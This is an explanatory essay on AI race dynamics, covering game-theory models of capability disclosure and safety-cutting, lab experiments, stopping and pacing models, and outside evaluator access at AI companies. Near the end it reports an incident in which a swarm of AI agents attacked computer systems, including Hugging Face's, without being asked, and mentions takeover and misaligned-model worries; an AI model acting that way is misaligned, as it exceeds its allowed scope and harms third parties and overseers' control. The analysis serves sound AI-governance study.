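In every row of the table, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because they can't tell when cutting corners would help them most. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, while teams that know everyone's take risks when they are evenly matched.

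This difference also explains why full disclosure is the worst case when µ is large. With private knowledge, a dangerous winner must be a weak team whose rivals are all weaker still, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. With public knowledge, the winner is dangerous if the top two teams are close together, a chance that shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ.

When µ is small and enmity (e) is below 1, full disclosure is safer than private knowledge. A runner-up that doesn't greatly mind the leader winning has little reason to take a bigger risk to overtake it, and a leader that can see the gap can be more careful. With two teams and a small µ, the winner's average safety is µ/(3e) if both capabilities are public and 2µ/(3(1 + e)) if they are private. The two are equal when e is 1, and the public figure is higher at any lower enmity. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest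 encouraging teams to share more about their capabilities when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep that information secret otherwise.

They add in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, which teams may need to reach an agreement. In the table, with µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the risk is 33% with private knowledge and 42% with disclosure. But if disclosure were part of a process that halved enmity, the risk would be 23%. Secrecy is therefore better only if enmity would stay about the same either way, which the model cannot predict.

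Fear of a more dangerous race could also help the teams agree. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the 2013 model to firms that can promise to give away part of an enormous profit from AI. In the extended model, firms that expect capabilities to be public usually expect a more dangerous race, and firms in more dangerous races accept such a promise on a wider range of terms.

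### When luck counts

In the 2013 model, a team with even the slightest advantage is certain to win. Two equally capable teams therefore abandon all safety precautions, since each could otherwise guarantee a win by being slightly less careful. Real research is less predictable, and a weaker team sometimes finds the right idea first.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep the same payoffs for a race between two states but let luck affect who wins. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

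1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The number m sets how decisive the race is. When m is 0, both states are equally likely to win, whatever their scores. As m grows without limit, the state with the better score always wins, as in the 2013 model. Suppose two equally capable states are equally careful, and one then gives up ten percentage points of safety. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 57% if m is 3, to 65% if m is 6 and to 73% if m is 10.

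Decisiveness is low when researchers have to search through many ideas without knowing which will work, and high when they know what to do and mainly need resources, for example because the new technology is an improved version of an existing one. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because giving up safety then raises the chance of winning by more.

Disclosure has two opposite effects in this model. States that discover they are far apart have less reason to compete, while states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. The second effect is easy to calculate for two states that know they are equally capable. A cut of ε raises a state's chance of winning by mε/4, and the win is worth es to it. The cut also costs ε/2, because the state wins half the time anyway. Each state therefore chooses

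s = 2 / (me),

up to 1. The next table compares this case with one in which the leader's capability is higher by a full point. Enmity is 0.9 in both.

| Decisiveness (m) | Level states: safety of each | Level states: risk | Leader's and laggard's safety | Unequal states: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 26% | 100% and 51% | 9% |
| 10 | 22% | 78% | 99% and 21% | 9% |
| No luck | 0% | 100% | 100% and 10% | 0% |

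Greater decisiveness makes the danger much higher when states are equally advanced, but hardly changes it when they are not. Whether disclosing their progress helps on balance depends on how often the states turn out to be close, and on how much risk they would have taken without knowing each other's position.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the cases for an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44. They find that public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6, and riskier above that. Solving their equations gives roughly these probabilities of disaster:

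| Decisiveness (m) | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 28% | 18% |
| 10 | 11% | 47% | 52% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% |

As decisiveness falls, equally capable states that know each other's capabilities soon become more careful, because a small cut in safety no longer gives them much of an advantage. Weak states that know only their own capabilities change less. They still don't know whether their rival is strong or weak, so they keep taking risks.

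In this example, disclosure lowers the risk by about ten percentage points when m is 3 and raises it by about five when m is 10. Raising m from 3 to 10 has a much larger effect, adding 19 points to the risk with private information and 34 with public information. When luck plays no part, the risk at these values is the same with private or public information, but under the 2013 formulas disclosure is clearly more dangerous when the range of capability is wider.

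The paper concludes that public knowledge keeps weak laggards from cutting corners, but its equations only partly support this. With m at 3 and enmity at 0.9, a state chooses a safety of 51% if it knows it is a full point behind, and 74% if it knows it is level. Total risk still falls because the leader takes full precautions and wins 82% of the time. Learning how far behind it is may therefore make a laggard more reckless, and the world is safer only if the laggard loses and its unfinished system does no harm.

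### Past races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and would soon have hundreds. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States hurried to build its own, and learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Honest disclosure would have shown the Americans that they were not behind.

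The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 had the opposite effect. Each country already knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the Americans had underestimated Soviet progress and were in no hurry until the launch showed them that they were narrowly behind. President Eisenhower gave the delayed American programme priority again, and it put a satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals.

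The Manhattan Project is an example of decisiveness changing during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb would work and of how long it would take. Spending rose until the project had cost 0.4% of American GDP, and the team went ahead with the first test although Edward Teller and others still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Fear of a German bomb drove much of this. Albert Einstein later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known the Germans would fail.

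These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they are weak evidence for the model because the paper chose them to illustrate it and they measure different things. The missile race produced more missiles, not necessarily less safe ones. South Africa's secrecy was also incomplete, since the United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel there.

### Experiments with people

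Experiments can test how people behave in races where the rules and payoffs are known exactly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran the experiment closest to these models, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies, and their main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

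The player who went furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner played unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

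The researchers had predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. The players didn't, even though unsafe play greatly reduced their expected payoff at 90%. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose safety would expect 59 units each, and two who never did would expect about 7. Each person's willingness to gamble, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

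The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous choice. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about twice as high after the rival had made an unsafe choice as after a safe one. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After rounds in which both players had chosen safety, players who were falling behind tended to make more unsafe choices, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. After making an unsafe choice themselves, players tended to make more unsafe choices when they were ahead. The researchers found all these patterns by exploring the data afterwards, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

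Players could always see each other's progress and previous choice, so the experiment can't show whether hiding progress would have made them safer, but it does suggest that what a developer reveals matters. In the theoretical models, developers disclose their capability, and each works out how careful the other will be. A developer that can see how careful its rival is being may simply copy it, whether the rival is cutting corners or taking care. Another limitation is that the experiment's setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster would hurt the loser as well.

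An older experiment did vary what people knew about their rivals, though it measured spending instead of safety. Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013), in *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games*, had groups of three play 60 contests in a row. In one version, one player won the whole prize, and each player's chance of winning equalled their share of the total spending. In the other, the players divided the prize in proportion to their spending. After each contest, players in some groups learned only their own results, while players in other groups also saw their rivals' spending and earnings.

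| Contest | Own results only | Rivals' results too |
|---|---|---|
| One winner, chosen partly by luck | 67% above equilibrium | 13% above |
| Shared prize | Close to equilibrium | About 20% above |

The figures are for the later rounds. In the contest with one winner, players who could see their rivals tended to work out the best response and wasted less money, while those who couldn't kept overspending even as they lost. When the prize was shared, the biggest spender usually earned the most, so seeing the results encouraged others to copy that player.

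This fits the finding that openness helps when luck matters, but the cause is different. Standard theory predicts that feedback will make no difference in either contest, but here it helped people learn from one round to the next. A developer racing to build advanced AI may not get 60 attempts to learn from.

In a follow-up, Fallucchi and colleagues let players in the contest with one winner choose whether to spend publicly or privately. Players kept the vast majority of their spending private, and overspending stayed about as high as when all spending was hidden. People may therefore choose secrecy even where openness would leave the group better off.

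Theory also predicts that hiding rivals' costs affects two-player contests differently from larger ones. Brookins and Ryvkin (2013) tested this with groups of two and four in *An experimental study of bidding in contests of incomplete information*, and their results only partly matched the theory.

Role-playing games are more realistic but give weaker evidence. In Intelligence Rising, which academics have developed since 2018, participants play out possible futures of AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), six years of these games support the fear that runaway competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws its lessons from structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators. The games had no comparison groups, so they can't isolate the effect of what players knew.

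### What the two models assume

Both models have each developer choose its safety once, but real developers choose repeatedly and can react to what they see. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy technologies before learning how to make them safe. It finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, related work on races over time finds that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. A wide gap can therefore be less reassuring than it looks in a model with one choice.

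When developers choose repeatedly, they can also reward restraint, which gives disclosure a second use. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), for example, when firms get information about their rivals later, they push a dangerous technology further before they stop.

The model also assumes that developers know the range of capabilities, how hostile their rivals are and exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds. The results are very sensitive to the last of these. With two teams, an enmity of 1, a µ of 2 and neither team's capability known, the risk is zero. If both teams think that cutting safety is three-quarters as dangerous as it is, they choose a safety of 67%, and the risk rises to 33%. If they think it is half as dangerous, they take no precautions and a disaster is certain. An error of this size matters more than the difference between private and public information in most rows of the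 first table. Telling developers how dangerous their own systems are may therefore be more useful than telling them how capable their rivals are.

The basic models also allow only the winner to cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this by making overall safety a weighted average of both states' safety. If the two count equally, the risk in their example with m at 10 and no information rises from 11% to 51%, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care and so takes less care. The risk also rises with the loser's weight when information is private or public. This weakens the case for disclosure between unequal rivals, which relies on the reckless laggard losing and doing no harm. The weighted average still understates the risk if each state's AI could cause a separate disaster.

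*Against racing to AGI* suggests that the winner couldn't dominate everyone else. If so, losing would be less bad and enmity lower, which favours disclosure in the 2013 model. The models also leave out some harms of recklessness that fall on the developer alone. A company may lose customers if it has a record of accidents, so it has a reason to be careful even when it expects to win.

Finally, in the basic model a disaster is equally bad for every player. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider states that differ in how much they mind a disaster, and suggest that autocracies may mind less than democracies, which tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a more reckless rival makes a careful state less careful too, whatever the two know about each other's capabilities. It is unclear whether autocracies would be less careful with AI, since their leaders would probably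 die in an extinction too.

### What developers can see today

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to the case in which nobody knows anything. Organisations knew their own resources but had no idea how hard advanced AI would be or which route would lead to it. That no longer describes the leading companies, which can test their systems and see how quickly they improve. Complete ignorance was the safest case in both models, but developers could return to it only if they stopped measuring their own progress, which they need to do to make their systems safe.

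Information about developers' capabilities is currently partly private and partly public. Rivals can test each other's released products, but a company may have stronger systems that it uses only internally. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between when a firm reaches a capability and when it deploys it. Rivals therefore know roughly where each developer stood some time ago. If their released systems are about equally good, they already know that they were close, and much of the harm that disclosure does in these models has already happened. Learning that one developer has a large hidden lead could then lower the risk, while learning that the hidden systems are also about equal would add little to it.

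Decisiveness is harder to judge. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 against exaggerating how certain AI progress was, partly because experts then thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress since then has weakened that argument. Current systems are also largely improved versions of earlier ones, which, according to their paper, suggests a decisive race.

Recent models use values of m on both sides of 6, the point where disclosure switches from helpful to harmful in the example with an enmity of 0.9. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state accepting a 15% risk of catastrophe has an 82% chance of beating an equally capable state that pauses. The contest formula above gives the same odds when m is about 10, and disclosure would then be slightly harmful in that example. At their higher level of uncertainty, m would be about 5 and disclosure would be slightly helpful.

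Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a similar contest between companies, based on the date when each reaches its goal. With Gan's numbers, a company that finishes a full year before its only rival has about a 71% chance of winning the commercial prize, so luck still matters a great deal. Gan didn't measure how much a lead improves the chance of winning, but set it to match the scenario's assumption that racing companies choose to spend half their computing power on research.

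Enmity may be a better guide. If leaders fear extinction far more than defeat, as Papenhausen argues, enmity is around 0.2 or lower. Disclosing capabilities is then safer than each developer knowing only its own, unless capability matters much more than cutting corners for winning the race. If leaders see defeat as nearly as bad as extinction, the case for keeping capabilities secret is stronger. Enmity is probably lower between two companies in the same country than between two hostile states, so a developer could reasonably tell a domestic rival more than one in a hostile state.

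A developer can also disclose only some information. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that the results of tests for dangerous abilities often reflect a system's general capability. Competitors who see the results could learn that they are falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. The paper suggests reporting only when a system has passed certain thresholds, which could be set high enough to hide the details. Such reports would alert governments to dangerous systems without giving close rivals an exact ranking. A laggard would still learn that it was behind, and both the equations and the experiment suggest that some laggards would respond by taking more risks.

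Any such report also has to be believable. Both models assume that whatever the players learn about each other is true. Khrushchev's false boasts about missiles caused the kind of race that the truth might have prevented. A developer may want to seem stronger than it is to discourage rivals, or weaker to keep them from hurrying, so rivals have little reason to believe its announcements unless someone else can check them.

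## Transparency as a condition for stopping or slowing down

A developer that slows down may lead its rival to slow down too, but only if the rival notices. A developer that secretly speeds up may start a race when its rival finds out. The one-shot models, in which disclosure can raise the risk, leave out these reactions. When developers can respond to each other, disclosure may also make restraint possible.

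At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, a July 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, opens with this exchange and works out how far two such firms would go before stopping.

### Two firms that stop for good

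In the model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As long as either firm is still advancing, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk is gone and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

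Suppose first that each firm sees at once when the other stops. If a firm level with its rival goes on a little longer, it raises its later profits by some percentage but risks losing all of them. If the rival stayed where it was, the firm should stop when the hazard rate reaches the percentage rate at which progress would increase its profits. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm ever goes beyond this point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue.

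Before reaching this ceiling, a firm would gain by continuing even if its rival stopped, as in the prisoner's dilemma below the stag hunt threshold. The leading firm always gets at least as far as a floor, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never begun.

In one of the paper's examples, the firms divide a growing market and the more advanced firm gets the larger share. The hazard starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows by about half in each unit. With one set of the paper's values, the floor comes after 1.9 units of time, when the chance that a disaster has happened is 44%, and the ceiling comes after 3.5, when the chance is 78%. In the equilibrium that the paper plots for these values, both firms continue to the ceiling. The values are only illustrative, but perfect transparency doesn't guarantee safety. It stops the firms from going further than their own profits justify,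 but those profits don't include everyone else's losses.

### When a stop is hard to see

Now suppose there is a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first loses profits as its rival advances, and the disaster can still happen until the rival notices and stops too. If the delay is long enough, stopping first is never in a firm's interest, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until the disaster happens.

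Fudenberg and Koh calculate the longest average delay at which stopping first is still worthwhile, for a case in which the hazard is constant and high enough that both firms would stop immediately if they could see each other. It is

(λ − α + β) / (rα),

where λ is the hazard rate, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and r is the discount rate, which measures how much less a firm values profits that arrive later. In the paper's example λ is 1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and r is 0.1, so the longest delay is 15 units of time.

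That is a very long delay, because a race in this example lasts only one unit on average before disaster. A firm that stops first has about a 6% chance that its rival will notice in time. Stopping first still breaks even because a safe joint stop is worth 8.5 times as much as a race. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the longest delay would fall to seven units, so firms need to learn sooner that a rival has stopped when the technology is less dangerous.

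With quicker detection, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example. But each would like to stop second, after gaining some ground on a rival that has already stopped, so they may go past the ceiling while each waits for the other, in what game theorists call a war of attrition. The wait is short when detection is fast, because the second firm gains little ground before it learns that the first has stopped. The paper's upper limit on the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

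### When each firm doubts the other

So far both firms have known that the other is rational. In the last part of the paper, each firm may instead be a reckless type that never stops, whatever happens. Trust is the probability a firm gives to its rival being rational. With the same example values and an average delay of two units, there are three zones:

- Low trust, below about 9%: neither firm stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
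- Medium trust, from 9% to 17%: there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which nobody ever stops.
- High trust, above 17%: immediate stopping is still an equilibrium, and a firm is now also willing to stop first. Two rational firms could still race until disaster, but the probability is limited. When trust is 50%, it is at most 4%.

The zones depend on two ways of stopping. Both firms can stop on an agreed date that each expects the other to keep, or one can stop alone and hope the other follows. Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, since a rational rival will follow sooner. It also makes it more attractive to continue past an agreed date and stop only after seeing proof that the rival has stopped.

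The table shows both effects when trust is about 8%. The payoffs come from the paper's formulas and are in multiples of a firm's current profit per unit of time. The two middle columns assume that a rational rival keeps to the agreed date.

| Average delay | Stop first | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof, then stop | Race for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.86 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.18 |
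| 0.25 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.18 |

When the delay is 4, waiting for proof takes so long that a firm does better by keeping to the date, and an early joint stop is an equilibrium. When the delay is 1, each firm does better by waiting for proof, and neither gains by stopping first, so they race until disaster. When the delay is 0.25, one firm gains by stopping alone, and a rational rival follows when it finds out. At this level of trust, the early joint stop becomes impossible once the average delay falls below about 2.3 units, and stopping becomes possible again below about 0.56.

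A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore be worse than none. This matters little if each firm really has only an 8% chance of being rational, because both are then rational in fewer than 1% of cases and disaster almost always happens whatever the monitoring. It matters more if two cautious firms each wrongly believe the other is reckless. In that case, evidence about a rival's intentions could help more than faster news about its progress.

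### Firms that can slow down and speed up again

Real companies can resume work after a pause, and a dangerous system can remain dangerous after development stops. Both facts change the results. *Racing to Ruin* notes that if the hazard persists after a stop, a firm deciding whether to continue cares about how fast the hazard is growing. A high but constant hazard can't stop the race, because the firm would face it whether it continued or stopped.

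In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published two months later, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total progress it has made. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The hazard is positive when the leading firm is above the threshold and zero otherwise, so if that firm pauses while above it, the hazard continues until the threshold catches up. Racing means moving at speed 1, and pacing means that both firms stay on the threshold by moving at speed g.

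If A is a firm's own capability and B is its rival's, its profit per unit of time is

e^(αA − βB),

where α is greater than β. Each firm would like to be ahead, but both earn more if both advance.

Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. A firm that races for 1/(1 − g) units of time instead of pacing gains one unit of capability and adds λ/(1 − g) to its accumulated hazard. If both firms give up that unit, each firm's profit falls by a factor of e^(α − β). If only one firm gives it up, its profit falls by a factor of e^α. Comparing these losses with the hazard avoided gives two cutoffs.

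| Hazard rate above the threshold | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

If the hazard grows as the leader moves further from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the growing one does.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moved faster, raising g to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Faster safety research therefore lets firms cooperate at lower levels of danger, as well as reducing the danger itself.

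Cooperation fails below the lower cutoff because no threat can deter a firm from breaking away. A firm that races alone sets the frontier, so it runs the same risk as if both were racing. Its profits are at least as high as in a joint race, because its rival can't be ahead of it. If a joint race is worth more to the firm than joint pacing, it therefore gains by breaking away even if its rival responds by racing for ever. With r at 3 and the other values as before, each firm gets 0.40 from joint pacing and 0.43 from joint racing at a hazard of 0.3. Under a further condition on how heavily firms discount the future, Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms starting level at the threshold will race for ever in every equilibrium.

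A hazard that is low in this sense can still be terrible for everyone else. At a hazard of 0.3, one unit of time above the threshold carries a 26% chance of disaster, and if the race never ends, disaster is certain. The firms race because they consider only their own profits and value later profits much less than earlier ones. According to the paper, pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also bore some of society's losses.

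Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer joint pacing, but neither can achieve it alone. In one of the paper's examples, a firm slightly ahead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing, which leaves the first firm about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced all along. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while the other firm races to catch up, and then both move at the speed of safety research. The threat of a permanent race can keep both firms at that pace.

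Firms also have to start pausing early enough. At a hazard of 0.8, the paper's formulas imply that two equally capable firms prefer to race forever once they are about 0.05 units of capability above the threshold, which they would reach in a tenth of a unit of time. Beyond that point, a pause would leave them without growth and still exposed to disaster for too long. A pacing agreement therefore may not hold if the firms wait until their systems are well beyond what safety research can handle.

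### Hidden internal models

In an extension of the model, a firm deploys each advance only after a fixed lag, L. Until then, its rival can't see the advance, and the advance affects neither profits nor the hazard. A firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can respond, and it keeps the lead even if the rival races from then on.

The paper gives a general formula for the value of cheating but no numerical example. With α at 2, β at 1, r at 3, g at 0.5 and a constant hazard λ, the formula becomes

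1/(1.5 + λ) − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) × [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)].

Pacing has a value of 0.4, so it continues as long as the value of cheating does not exceed 0.4. The lags in the table were calculated for this reference from the paper's formula.

| Hazard rate | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

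The firms can tolerate a longer lag when the hazard is higher, because a firm that cheats is also exposed to the disaster. Pacing still works with a lag of up to about 0.35 units of time at a hazard of 0.8, but only up to about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6.

A unit of time here is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. With α at 2, that gain multiplies its profit by about 7.4 if its rival stands still. If a unit of time were a year, 0.35 would be about four months and 0.09 about one month. These figures shouldn't be applied to a real company, because with r at 3 a firm would value a profit due in a year at only 5% of the same profit today, making it far more impatient than most investors.

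Transparency about internal models therefore helps only when the hazard is at least 0.5 but below 1. Below 0.5, firms won't pace even if they see everything, and from 1 upwards they can pace without seeing each other's hidden work. Even between 0.5 and 1, racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is, so disclosure makes pacing possible but doesn't ensure it.

The assumption that an internal model has no effect until its release is doubtful, because a company can use the model to build the next one. That would make a hidden lead more valuable, so pacing would probably last only if the lags were shorter. An unreleased model could also cause a disaster itself.

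### The case against building AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo made both of these dangers central to his 2025 AI Futures Project essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it existed. He expected the gap to widen for artificial general intelligence (AGI), because company leaders would fear a public backlash, a shutdown, and competitors racing harder to catch up. Meanwhile, he expected them to use the AI to automate research and quickly build stronger systems.

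A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the most powerful AI in the world was safe. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a misaligned system that its makers believed was aligned. Even if the system was aligned, the same group might be able to use it to take over the government.

Kokotajlo once thought openness was bad for humanity. He feared that it would cause an intense race, and that the winner would be either a developer that cut corners on safety or one that used its AI to seize power. He gives three main reasons for changing his mind. First, rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, so an announcement would hardly speed them up, and China's government would probably learn the secret anyway. Second, he came to see it as a mistake to treat openness as a single scale from published weights to complete secrecy. Third, he had relied on good people reaching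 AGI first, but came to think that even they would be tempted to abuse their power.

The Manhattan Project is his main example of secrecy that kept information from the wrong people. Its leaders hid it from Congress, partly for fear of losing their funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo proposes a compromise in which companies disclose capabilities and safety arguments without releasing the weights. Once a company's AI reached certain scores, the company would publish the best results of its internal models, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to them, and publish its case that the models were safe. Employees could criticise that case in public without asking permission. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the systems. He concedes that some bad actors would learn things sooner, but thinks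 leaders tend to exaggerate this risk.

His first reason overlooks that rivals who can't go any faster can still take less care, which is how disclosure does harm in the one-shot models. The reason is also weaker if rivals are willing to slow down, because news of a breakthrough might then push them back into a race. But the repeated models also support his proposal, since willing rivals need to see each other's internal progress before they can safely slow down together.

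Someone replying to the forum version of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* doubts that openness would spread power. They argue that whoever sets a superintelligence's goals ends up in control, so if the developers tell the president, control passes to the president. They add that publicity may lead the government to take over any attempt at a democratic process. This objection doesn't challenge the benefits of openness for safety research and pacing.

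### What outside evaluators can reveal

A company may be willing to show an outside evaluator information it would never show its rivals. The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for its work with AI companies, though they have given it access to models and free use of them.

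For a review released in March, METR (2026) worked from an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see. An outsider with only the published version would have found the argument much harder to judge.

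In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks from evaluators, who may also work for other developers.

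METR had such access for a separate investigation, published on 5 November. Over about 11 weeks it studied internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

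Much of the evidence came from models that the public couldn't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. The July model was at least three months old when METR's report appeared. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the rate of progress had barely changed. Hidden capability therefore made it easier to misjudge how fast the company was moving.

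Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

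The redactions fit the distinction between disclosing capabilities and publishing research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm responding to a rival needs to know how advanced the rival is, but not what methods it used. METR published an estimate of the speed, while Anthropic withheld the methods. Fudenberg and Koh name METR as an example of an evaluator that could shorten the lag in this way.

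But an evaluator would need to be much faster and more precise to police an agreement. If the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, METR might not be able to tell whether a company had halved its pace. A rival would also have to trust a number whose supporting evidence it couldn't see. Evaluators inside every leading company, using the same measures and reporting often, would be more useful than a single investigation of one company.

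### Proposals to pace the frontier

Anthropic's evaluators are part of a larger plan, which Amodei (2026) set out in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies should slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. A more capable swarm with similar faults, he wrote, might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

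His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Every leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with careful attention to verification.

Amodei calls the evaluators the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable, and they have the same role in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic committed unilaterally to admitting them. *Racing to Ruin* implies that going first makes sense if rivals are likely to notice and follow, and OpenAI soon promised to admit evaluators too. But admitting evaluators requires a company to give up much less than slowing down does, so OpenAI's promise is little evidence of whether either company would follow the other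 into a real slowdown.

Amodei also thinks the timing of a slowdown matters. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. They can learn more from today's models, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the speed of safety research depends on how capable existing models are, whereas Fudenberg and Koh treat it as fixed. But waiting for more informative models risks losing the chance to pause, since Fudenberg and Koh's results also suggest that firms far above the safety threshold won't agree to one.

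In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that AI carries "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He called for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely, and pacing. But he still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

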